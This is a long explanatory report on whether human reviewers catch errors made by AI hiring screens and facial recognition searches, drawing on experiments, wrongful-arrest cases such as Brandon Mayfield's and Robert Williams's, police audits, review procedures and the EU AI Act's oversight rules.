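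Jobindex's recruiters can at least search the whole database for candidates the software omits, but many reviewers elsewhere can't. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a survey of executives in which 88% agreed that screening rejects qualified applicants whose CVs don't exactly match the job description. A manager who reads only the applications that pass screening can't correct those rejections.

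Other research gives reason to doubt that recruiters will reliably resist a poor list. Kaya and Bogers cite evidence that biased recommendations from language models can alter people's hiring decisions. In another study they describe, the software balanced its lists by gender before people chose from them. This removed the bias in some professions, but in others people's own preferences brought it back. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people become less attentive when the AI is good. If so, improving the software could make some reviewers less useful.

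### What applicants think a human adds

An employer might keep a person in the process because applicants like it, even if that person corrects nothing. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each person made eight choices. The systems varied at random in who made the decision and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also varied in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human alternative from the start or an independent check for bias.

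People were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it involved a human. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the likelihood by a statistically indistinguishable 28.5 points. An appeal raised it by about 16 points and the bias check by about 7.

Applicants didn't value a human more in systems that made more errors, as they should have if they wanted one mainly to correct errors. The advantage of having a human was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of an appeal didn't rise with the error rate either.

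People also cared little about whether the human could see the errors. In one version, the AI made suggestions and a human decided about everyone. In another, the AI rejected some applicants first and a human decided among the rest, so no human would see anyone the AI had wrongly rejected. Applicants preferred the first version by only three points, and that preference didn't grow with the error rate.

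One innocent explanation for these results is that people took the stated error rate to cover the whole system, including any corrections the human made. The choices were also hypothetical, and people weren't told how carefully the human worked, but real applicants have roughly the same information. An employer who adds a reviewer can therefore expect applicants to find the system more acceptable, whether or not the reviewer ever changes a decision. Winning the same acceptance by rejecting fewer good applicants would cost much more.

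### When people and AI beat the better of the two

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, on people working with AI. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the meta-analysis, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the task was to make a decision and to improve results when it was to create something. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect.

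The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and usually beat both when people were better. Most of the later experiments fit this pattern. People who questioned GPT-3.5 did worse than its standard answers, and people with prediction sets beat the model only in the task where they could already beat it unaided. The fact-checkers improved on a machine that was more accurate than they were overall, but only because they judged the sentences on which they were better. The medical experts are a partial exception, since they were better than their model but still gained little accuracy from it.

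Choosing from a list is a decision task, so the averages are discouraging for reviewers. But in a face search with a good photograph and no threshold, the software does better than the reviewer only if the person sought is in the database. Otherwise, the reviewer does better. Reviewers can't tell from the list whether the person is in the database.

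## Police records and wrongful arrests after database searches

Police records include cases in which a reviewer chose someone from a list that didn't contain the right person. The best-documented cases show how the error got past each person who could have stopped it, but not how often this happens. When a reviewer rejects a wrong candidate, there is usually nothing to report, and an error that nobody notices looks like a solved case. The errors that become public tend to be those an innocent person could disprove, for example with bank records or an obvious difference in height.

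### Brandon Mayfield and four examiners

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and shared images of them with the FBI. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, traces how the FBI matched one of those prints to the wrong man.

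An FBI examiner marked features of a fingerprint and searched a database of tens of millions of people. The software returned 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The man who had left the print, Ouhnane Daoud, wasn't on the list, so the correct decision was to reject all 20.

The examiner found as many as ten features that seemed to agree with Mayfield's print, an unusually close resemblance for prints from different people. According to the inspector general, the FBI's examiners then reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print and began to find matching details in the smudged one that weren't really there. Part of the smudged print didn't fit Mayfield's at all, and they explained this as a separate touch.

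A second examiner, who had retired from the FBI and worked for it on contract, verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. Both knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. None of the three knew then that he was a Muslim, so his religion can't explain the original mistake.

In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to defend the match instead of redoing the comparison. By then, investigators had learned about Mayfield's religion and that he had once represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. The inspector general concluded that this information probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider.

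Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him as a material witness. The court then appointed an independent fingerprint expert, who knew that the FBI had already made an identification. On 19 May the expert told the court that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police informed the FBI that they had matched the print to Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification a few days later.

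Four American examiners had now agreed on the wrong man. If each had independently had a 28.1% chance of being misled (the rate for the more deceptive pair of prints in Koehler and Liu's test), all four would have made the same mistake only about 0.6% of the time. That suggests this pair was even more deceptive or the examiners' judgements weren't independent, and the inspector general's account gives reason to suspect both. But examiners compare so many prints that such a rare agreement will sometimes happen by chance, and this case is famous because it was unusual.

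The Spanish police examined the same print and rejected Mayfield as a match, so human reviewers could catch the error. The Spanish reviewers weren't colleagues of the first examiner and hadn't found Mayfield themselves. The FBI treated their disagreement as something to overcome, which removed much of its value as a check.

### Robert Williams and a witness who had only seen the video

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Hill (2020) described in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* how the investigation led to Robert Williams. A Michigan State Police analyst searched for the thief's face using a still from the shop's security video. The search results included a photograph from Williams's expired licence.

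The analyst picked Williams from the hundreds of faces that the software had returned and sent Detroit police a report that named only him as an investigative lead. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification.

Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a lineup of six and showed the lineup to a contractor who worked on preventing theft at the shop. She hadn't been there when the thief took the watches, but she had watched the security video, and she picked Williams.

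The contractor knew only what the camera had recorded, so she was repeating the analyst's comparison, probably with less time and training. A witness who had met the thief might have remembered his height, voice or a better view of his face. The lineup also put Williams at a disadvantage, since he was the only one of the six the software had picked out.

Police used her choice to get an arrest warrant. They arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they could see that he wasn't the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Detroit later settled his lawsuit.

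Only an in-person comparison with Williams exposed the error. The detectives could have looked for other evidence first, such as where he was during the theft. Everyone who had supported the match relied on the same footage or on someone else's interpretation of it.

Two other wrongful arrests in Detroit followed face searches and lineups. In 2019, police arrested Michael Oliver after a teacher picked Oliver as the man who had grabbed a phone from him. Anderson reported in the Detroit Free Press in 2020 that Oliver had tattoos on his arms, but the man in the video had none.

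The third was Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested in 2023 for a carjacking. *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2025 law review article by Rouse, reports that a witness chose her from a lineup that police had built around a search result. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had indicated that the carjacker wasn't. She spent 11 hours in jail, and prosecutors took a month to drop the case.

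The witnesses in these two cases had seen the culprit, so their choices could have added evidence beyond the search result. But the search had produced a look-alike for them to choose, and in both cases they were wrong.

### Arrests in Fargo and Jacksonville Beach

Police don't always use a witness to check a match. In 2025, detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to take money from banks. A face search led them to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Television station WDAY reported in March 2026 that a detective had then looked at her driving licence photograph and social media accounts. In the court papers, he wrote that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour.

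The detective already knew whom the search had suggested when he made that statement, so it was not the separate finding it appears to be. He was checking for the same kind of resemblance that had led the search to suggest her. Long brown hair, for instance, would be weak evidence even without a search, because so many women have it.

Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before they took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then obtained bank records showing she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the case, and she got out on Christmas Eve. Fargo police could have asked for those records before seeking her arrest.

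CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported that police arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He too had told police that he was far away, more than 300 miles by his account. Police doubted him mainly because software had matched his photograph to an image of the suspect.

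The police used the search result to test an alibi that could have shown whether the result was wrong. Action News Jax, a local television station, reported that the software had rated Dillon a 93% match. An officer could easily misread that as a 7% chance of error.

The authorities later cleared Dillon. In June 2026, he became a plaintiff in a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed against the Jacksonville Beach police and others. The ACLU argues that police let the software "stand in for an investigation". McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, also blames officers for treating the software's candidates as probable cause for arrest instead of investigating them independently.

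### How many wrongful arrests are known

Nobody keeps an official count of wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches in the United States. Published totals differ because they cover different places and dates.

| Who counted | Area | Wrongful arrests or misidentifications |
|---|---|---|
| Innocence Project, by early 2024 | United States | At least 7 |
| Washington Post, January 2025 | United States | 8 |
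| Published reports, March 2026 | United States | At least 9 |
| CBS News, June 2026 | United States | Over a dozen |
| Legal Aid Society, as reported in December 2026 | New York City, over five years | 7 |

The oldest figure, the Innocence Project's count of seven people, is still in use. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, repeated it in November 2026 and added that six of the seven were Black.

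According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the New York figure comes from the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. New York police arrested none of the eight people in the Washington Post's count. The two lists plus Lipps and Dillon make 17 known cases. That is consistent with "over a dozen" and suggests that the national counts missed several of the New York cases.

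The seventeen known cases are a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. In most of them, the person had unusually good evidence of innocence. A man of the right height who lived near the scene and was home alone that evening would find it much harder to show that the software had picked the wrong person. He might not know that police had used it.

Police may be running more searches, and lawyers and reporters now know what to look for, so the increase from seven to 17 doesn't show that searches have become less reliable.

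### What police records say about rejected lists

Figures from New York suggest that reviewers reject much of what the software returns. O'Neill (2019), then the city's police commissioner, wrote in *How Facial Recognition Makes You Safer* that detectives submitted 7,024 face search requests in 2018. Reviewers returned possible matches in 1,851 cases, which led to 998 arrests. The department's website reports 9,850 requests and 2,510 possible matches for 2019. In both years, about three-quarters of requests produced no possible match.

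These reviewers seem to have been more cautious than the passport officers who picked a wrong face from so many lists. The comparison is rough because requests without a match include both probes too poor to search and lists that a reviewer rejected. The figures also do not show how many of the rejected lists contained the right person.

In 2020, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said that if his officers relied on the software alone, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time. He was defending human review, and if the figure was roughly right, reviewers had to reject nearly every top candidate. But it was an estimate he gave at a meeting, and he did not say how often his reviewers were wrong.

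The 998 arrests are the closest thing to a count of successes. They undoubtedly include people who committed the crimes, but an arrest doesn't prove that the match was right, and O'Neill didn't say how many led to convictions. If New York made about 1,000 such arrests in each of the five years Legal Aid's count covers, the seven wrongful arrests in that count would be about one in 700. If the arrest figure is right, the true rate must be at least that high, because Legal Aid can count only the cases it knows about.

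A search can also help free someone. Hill (2022), in *Clearview AI, Used by Police to Find Criminals, Now in Public Defenders' Hands*, described a Florida man charged with killing a friend by reckless driving. He said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used a face search to identify a stranger who had pulled him from the wreck. The stranger confirmed that he had been in the passenger seat, which the photograph didn't show, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

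New York's facial recognition searches have become harder to track since 2019. At a February 2025 city council hearing, council member Tiffany Cabán complained that the police department's facial recognition website was out of date, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). Without newer figures, nobody outside the department can tell whether reviewers still reject most requests now that the software is better.

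### Reviews that didn't happen

Experiments measure what people do when they review a list, but audits have found that agencies sometimes skip the review or give it to untrained people.

The GAO's 2023 report *Facial Recognition Services* covered seven US federal law enforcement agencies, all of which had initially let staff use outside face search services without requiring training in facial recognition. Staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required. At the FBI, only about 5% of the roughly 200 people with access to one service had completed the bureau's course.

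Those 60,000 searches weren't necessarily wrong, and a short course might not have helped much, since experience alone didn't help the passport officers. But an agency that promises review by trained staff should at least know whether its staff have had any training.

New York's rules require a second team member to check a match and a supervisor to approve it before it reaches detectives, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). On 17 November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation, which oversees the police through an inspector general, published an audit of how police follow such rules. The audit found that police largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, but that there were gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, The Chief reported.

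News summaries of the audit report about 26,000 face searches in 2025 but disagree about which unit ran them. One CaraComp post attributes them to the Facial Identification Section, which handles ordinary requests from detectives, and another attributes them to the Intelligence Division. According to both posts, about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went ahead without the required supervisor's review. The first post puts that number at about 8,700. Since 8,700 is about a third of 26,000, the second post's attribution fits these figures better.

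The missing reviews don't show how many errors got through. A supervisor who already knows what the analyst decided might approve nearly everything, in which case skipping the review would change little. If supervisors catch many errors, some of the 8,700 searches probably produced names they would have rejected. To find out, auditors would have to compare reviewed and unreviewed searches whose correct answers are known.

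Even careful review by one unit doesn't protect people if detectives can take a rejected search to another. The Legal Aid Society (2025) complained that an intelligence unit had produced matches after the main face search unit had found none. Suppose each unit wrongly names someone in 10% of searches for people who aren't in the database. If detectives try the second unit whenever the first finds nobody, and the units' errors are independent, the chance of a wrong name rises to 19%.

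Poor records also make it hard for auditors to tell what happened. When the inspector general reviewed New York's surveillance technology in 2022, the office couldn't audit the police department's search requests or the images its staff had altered before searching, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*. Alterations can matter because an analyst who fills in missing parts of a face gives the software features that may not belong to the culprit. The 2026 audit seems to have found a more extreme practice, in which investigators used photographs of well-known people as stand-ins, against department policy, according to CaraComp.

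### How a search can disappear from the case

Rouse's term "witness-washing" describes a way of hiding a machine's role. Police search a database for a face, put one of the results in a lineup and show it to a witness. If the witness picks that person, the police and prosecutors present the choice as an ordinary eyewitness identification and never mention the search.

Rouse argues that this keeps the technology out of court. Normally, a party that relies on a scientific technique must call an expert, whom the other side can question about its reliability, but a witness's identification requires no expert. Police first used face searches to identify suspects in 2001, but Rouse found only three appeal decisions that discussed them in the following 24 years, none of which assessed whether the technology was reliable.

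Police records give this argument some support. In *Police seldom disclose use of AI facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer examined records from more than 1,000 investigations that had used face searches. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or credited a witness or another officer. Rouse estimates that prosecutors have presented tens or hundreds of thousands of cases this way, but that figure is much less certain because concealed searches are hard to count.

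One objection is that police don't normally have to explain every tip that led them to a suspect. In 2017, a Maryland appeals court took this view and described a face search as "simply a guide to put the investigator on the right track". If an anonymous caller names a man and a witness then identifies him, the case depends on the witness, and the caller's reliability hardly matters.

That reasoning works for a caller who knew nothing about the culprit's appearance. But a face search puts a look-alike in the lineup, which makes the witness's choice weaker evidence. The defence can't make that point to a jury unless it knows about the search.

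The rest of the candidate list could also help the defence, because it shows who else resembles the culprit. Rouse recounts that a court convicted Richard Jones of robbery in 2000 after a witness identified him. Many years later, investigators found another man who looked strikingly like Jones and had links to an address involved in the crime. The witness couldn't tell the two men's photographs apart, and a court threw out the conviction. A face search produces possible doubles every time, whereas Jones learned of his by luck, from other prisoners.

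Defendants may not get to see all the photographs that a face search returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida man convicted of selling drugs argued that prosecutors should have given him the other photographs from a face search. The appeals court rejected his claim, partly because he couldn't show that the people in those photographs looked like the culprit, which he could hardly have done without seeing them. But in 2023, a New Jersey appeals court overturned a decision denying a defendant information about a face search.

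Secrecy also weakens some police claims about accuracy. New York police officials told the city council in February 2025 that their face searches had led to no wrongful convictions, according to citymeetings.nyc's *False positive rates and addressing misidentification in facial recognition* (2025). They may be right, but a person who went to prison after a wrong match and never learned of the search would appear in the records as someone a witness had identified.

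### Is a match "only a lead"?

Police departments usually reply that a search result is only a lead, and that a wrongful arrest happens when officers ignore this. New York's written policy, NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (updated February 2026), doesn't allow a search result alone to count as probable cause. A spokesperson told the Amsterdam News (2025) that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" the technology. Detroit's chiefs blamed poor detective work for the arrests of Williams and Woodruff.

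The cases support part of this reply. Lipps's bank records, Woodruff's pregnancy and Oliver's tattoos could all have cleared them before their arrests, and checking these required no skill at comparing faces. *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025) similarly found that police could have ruled out most of the eight people in its count through basic checks. If detectives made such checks every time, even a fairly inaccurate reviewer would do much less harm.

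But police can easily satisfy a rule against arresting someone *solely* because of a match without finding any independent evidence, as Trevis Williams's arrest in New York in April 2025 shows. After a woman reported that a man had exposed himself in Manhattan, police ran a face search on security video. They put Williams in a lineup, and she picked his photograph, the Amsterdam News reported. The police could then cite an eyewitness as well as a search result, even though Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches.

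In both Detroit and New York, police took another step after the search. They showed a witness a face that the software had selected for its resemblance to the suspect, and counted the witness's answer as confirmation. An officer could follow the exact wording of the rule and still make the same arrest.

The *Arrested by AI* investigation obtained detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them had arrested people matched by software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. With 15 departments involved, the problem isn't limited to one careless detective. But the records don't show what share of arrests were made this way, and a single case could be enough for a department to be counted.

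British police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't realise that results from searches of recorded images were intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results and taken inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that some users had uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces.

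Officials can also give the warning less weight as a case proceeds. The analyst in Robert Williams's case reported that he was only a lead, but the people who approved the warrant also had a witness's identification to consider. In New York, Trevis Williams spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence said it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

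## Which review procedures reduce error, and what the law requires

A warning that a match is only a lead doesn't make the reviewer's choice more accurate, and detectives may ignore it. The ACLU of Maryland told the state's police that officers had received such a warning before most of the known wrongful arrests. An office might do more by changing what reviewers see, whom it chooses for the job, and how it combines their answers with the software's.

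### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the machine's verdict makes at least one judgement the verdict can't influence. Hua's *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis, tested whether this order helps people catch the machine's errors. In the first experiment, 74 people judged 80 pairs of faces. For each pair, they answered "same" or "different", saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and then gave a final answer. The system was wrong on four of the 80 pairs. A comparison group from an earlier study saw the system's verdict before giving any answer.

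Judging first didn't seem to help. When the system was wrong, people who had judged first gave the right final answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% in the comparison group. The difference could easily be due to chance, because each person saw very few wrong verdicts and the two groups came from separate studies.

Hua's 74 participants saw a wrong verdict from the system 296 times in all. Based on Hua's percentages, they were right in about 232 of those cases before they saw the verdict but in only 191 afterward, because they gave up 42 right answers to agree with the system and corrected just one wrong answer. Of the 105 system errors they ended up endorsing, they had initially rejected 42 (40%).

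Forbidding people to change their answers would have prevented those 42 mistakes but lowered accuracy overall. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer on almost 10% of pairs and away from it on only 0.5%.

Being sure of their first answer did little to stop people from being swayed by the system's errors. In a second experiment, 56 students also rated how sure they were. When the system was wrong, they moved towards its verdict 43% of the time even if they had first answered "definitely".

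An office can easily record a reviewer's answer both before and after the reviewer sees the machine's. A detective who reads only the final answer can't tell whether the reviewer changed it to agree with the machine. With both on file, the detective can treat the first as a separate judgement and any change as the machine's influence.

A reviewer working from a candidate list can't judge entirely independently of the machine, but can study the probe first. In linear sequential unmasking, a forensic procedure, examiners record the probe's features before they see any candidate and document any changes they make afterwards. This is meant to prevent the backwards reasoning in the Mayfield case. It takes extra time, and it can't help much when two prints really are alike. Neither the passport experiment nor Dror and Wertheim's experiment with fingerprint lists tested the procedure, so they don't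 show how many errors it would prevent.

### Shuffling the list and hiding the scores

To keep examiners from neglecting the lower candidates, as Gibb and Riemen fear they will, software could show the list in random order without scores. Dror and Wertheim found that a candidate's position affected misses, so there is some reason to expect fewer misses, though look-alikes would be no easier to reject.

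Shuffling the shortlist hides useful information, because with good photographs a person who is on file nearly always comes first. It also makes reviewers spend time on faces they could have skipped. But rank only helps reviewers choose between candidates, not decide whether the right person is on the list.

The office can also reveal the rank after the reviewer has chosen. Suppose that half of the candidates a reviewer picks from shuffled lists are the right person, and that 90% of the right picks were at rank 1, compared with 30% of the wrong ones. Learning that a pick was at rank 1 then triples the odds that it is right (90/30), which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If the pick was ranked lower, the probability falls to 12.5%.

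Now suppose the reviewer sees the ranks from the start, and 80% of the wrong picks are at rank 1 because the reviewer favours the top candidate. A pick at rank 1 would be right only about 53% of the time. These shares are invented, and an office would have to measure its own. Rank is therefore a more useful check on the reviewer's choice when it hasn't influenced that choice.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

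Blind verification is meant to stop a second reviewer from agreeing out of deference, as the later examiners in the Mayfield case may have done.

Even if an office hides the first reviewer's conclusion, the second reviewer can guess it when the office sends only positive findings for verification. To prevent this, the office would also have to send some lists in which the first reviewer found no match. The second reviewer should get the whole candidate list in a new order, because sending only one face would reveal whom the first reviewer chose.

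The effect depends heavily on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each list has eight candidates, and the office names one only if both reviewers choose the same person. Each reviewer wrongly chooses someone from 40% of the lists that don't include the target, and finds the target in 60% of the lists that do.

| How the reviewers' errors are related (illustrative) | Wrong person named, target-absent list | Right person named, target-present list |
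|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 40% | 60% |
| Two reviewers, unrelated errors spread evenly over the eight faces | 2% | 36% |
| Two reviewers, unrelated errors that always fall on the same look-alike | 16% | 36% |
| Two reviewers who always make the same choice | 40% | 60% |

The fingerprint studies suggest that two examiners rarely make the same false identification on ordinary pairs but can on the most deceptive ones. In the middle two rows, adding the second reviewer means the office loses 24 of every 60 hits and spends extra working time. An office could recover some of those hits by sending disagreements to a third blind reviewer.

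### Averaging separate judgements

Requiring reviewers to agree discards information about how sure each one was. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested averaging ratings instead. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of faces from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the professionals and super-recognisers had three months to do so. Four algorithms scored the same pairs, and the researchers rescaled those scores to match the human ratings.

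Accuracy has the same meaning as in the European proficiency test, so guessing would score 50%.

| Who or what rated the pairs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| 31 students | 68% |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 76% |
| 13 super-recognisers | 83% |
| 30 face reviewers | 87% |
| 57 face examiners | 93% |
| Best algorithm | 96% |
| Ten students, averaged | 88% |
| Two face reviewers, averaged | 93% |
| Four face examiners, averaged | 100% |
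| One face examiner and the best algorithm, averaged | 100% |

Averaging one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's was more accurate than using either alone or averaging two examiners' judgments. Phillips and colleagues take this as a sign that people and software have different weaknesses.

Averaging an examiner's ratings with an algorithm's can correct the examiner's mistakes. Suppose an examiner is unsure about a same-person pair and rates it 0, but rates a different-person pair +1, which puts the two in the wrong order. The algorithm rates them +2 and −2. The averages are +1 and −0.5, so the order is now correct.

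Phillips and colleagues collected the judgements separately and combined them with a formula. An examiner who is unsure gives a rating near zero, which leaves the decision mostly to the algorithm. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people saw an accurate system's verdicts and decided for themselves how much weight to give them. They often overruled the system when it was right, and they always did worse than the system alone. This difference in procedure may explain why the two studies' results appear to conflict.

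The people's skill also differed. The examiners were nearly as accurate as the best algorithm, but Carragher and Hancock's participants were about 14 to 22 points less accurate than the study's more accurate systems. A formula for combining two judgments can't make up for one of them being inaccurate. When Phillips and colleagues averaged an examiner with their oldest algorithm, which scored 68%, the result was no better than the examiner alone.

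The 100% means that at least half of the combinations of an examiner and the best algorithm ranked all 12 same-person pairs above all eight different-person pairs. An office would still have to decide how high an average score must be to count as a match, and 20 pairs are too few to reveal rare errors. In a database search, the software has already used its scores to pick the candidates, so most of them will score highly, and averaging the score in again adds less than it did with these pairs.

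Averaging takes little extra time if reviewers already rate each candidate. Persuading people to accept a formula's result as final may be harder.

### Choosing reviewers by test

Offices could gain a lot by choosing different reviewers. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop of researchers, police and government staff, who agreed unanimously that only proven performance should qualify someone as an expert, and that experience and training aren't enough. In 29 comparisons between professionals and novices, collected from 12 papers, forensic examiners and super-recognisers reliably did better than the general population, but the vast majority of review staff didn't.

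A reviewer's job title does not guarantee accuracy. In the 20-pair test by Phillips and colleagues, some examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers scored below the typical student. Every group except the students also had at least one member who made no errors.

According to the workshop's report, the ability to identify faces is stable over time, largely genetic and can be measured about as reliably as IQ. A good test should therefore predict later performance. The benefits of training have appeared small in before-and-after studies. The workshop suggested that large organisations probably already employ super-recognisers in unrelated jobs and could reassign them.

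Testing staff costs little compared with having every list reviewed twice, but good tests are scarce. In 2020 only three standard tests were suitable for experts, and people who retake a test may remember the faces. The test also has to resemble the job, so reviewers who will work with candidate lists should be tested on some that don't contain the right person. Someone who is excellent at recognising a face might still choose too readily when it isn't there. This matters particularly for super-recognisers, who made confident false matches in the European test.

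### Planting cases with known answers

Hidden tests like the Houston laboratory's can show how someone performs on a busy afternoon two years after being hired, which a test before hiring can't. Face search offices could run them by planting searches for volunteers' faces, with only some of the volunteers in the database.

The number of tests an office needs depends on how low an error rate it wants to establish. If a reviewer raises false alarms at a rate of *p*, the chance of no errors on *n* target-absent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the office needs about 300 tests without an error, because 0.99^300 is just under 5%. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

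Suppose a reviewer checks 60 lists a day, as the passport officers did. If one list in 100 is a target-absent test, completing 300 tests takes about 500 working days, or roughly two years. If one list in 20 is a test, it takes 100 days. Pooling ten reviewers' results is ten times faster, but it could hide a reviewer who makes most of the errors, as one did in the 2022 fingerprint test. The office would need separate target-present tests to measure misses.

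Someone has to make the tests realistic and intercept the results before a detective acts on them. The tests give the office an error rate that doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinion of who was right. The office can also try a shuffled list or a second reviewer and see whether the rate falls.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and overrule it, according to the European Commission's page *Article 14*, which reproduces the rule with amendments to July 2026. The system's supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

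Being aware of automation bias may not help reviewers much. Carragher and Hancock's participants knew that the system made mistakes and still missed many of them, although those experiments didn't test a warning about automation bias.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face from recorded footage. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An employer's shortlist of applicants needs oversight but not this double check.

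The rule doesn't clearly require the two people to work independently. According to the Act's introduction, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, one of them may be the system's operator, and it "could be sufficient" for the system to log their separate checks automatically. Two officers could apparently comply even if the second knew the first's decision before confirming the match, though a court might interpret "separately" more strictly.

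The double check also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. Police forces are exempt only if such a law applies, but a government could use one to exempt them in cases where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

As originally passed, the European Commission's *Article 26* bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely" on a search of recorded images. This has the same weakness as New York's policy, because police could satisfy the rule by adding a witness's choice from a lineup. The article also requires police to document every search in the case file. That would make searches harder to hide, but the article gives only regulators access to these records, so defendants would have to rely on other laws to see them.

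None of these rules applied yet in December 2026. Amendments delaying them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for this group of high-risk systems.

It is still unclear whether the Act will require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which a regulator could read as a demand for proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that a trained person was present with the power to overrule the system, but only an experiment could show whether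 that person does so at the right times. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 didn't settle the question, because it covered only which systems count as high-risk and left compliance for later (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

Article 14 also requires an office that averages ratings by formula, the most accurate method in the 20-pair test, to let a person overrule the result. But people who can overrule an accurate system tend to do so too often. The office could at least ask for the reviewer's rating before the calculation and require a written reason for any later change.

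### Detroit's limits on lineups

Detroit's rules deal mainly with what happens after the review. They come from the settlement agreement in Robert Williams's lawsuit, which is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The court can enforce them until June 2028.

Police may no longer put someone in a photo lineup just because a face search suggested that person. A supervisor must first make sure that other reliable evidence points to the suspect. If a witness then picks the suspect, officers still need independent evidence beyond the search result and the witness's choice to make an arrest. Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup, which would have ruled out the contractor who picked Williams after watching the video. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which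 one shows the suspect.

These limits make it much harder to treat one resemblance as two pieces of evidence. They would also work with a mediocre reviewer, since a wrong candidate with no other evidence against him shouldn't reach a witness. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented Williams, says that every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit resulted from a lineup based only on a face search.

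The rules discourage fillers who look too much like the suspect, including faces found by a search. That makes sense for most lineups, but it may put some innocent suspects at risk of being misidentified. If other evidence allows police to show a suspect whom the software found, he may still resemble the culprit more than the fillers do. According to Yuen, Wells's remedy was to find fillers with a second face search, which would conflict with this rule.

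The settlement requires a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each lead, but neither has to work blind. Detroit's police department had adopted a similar policy after Williams's arrest, with "three independent sign offs", according to a police statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). That policy was in force when police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

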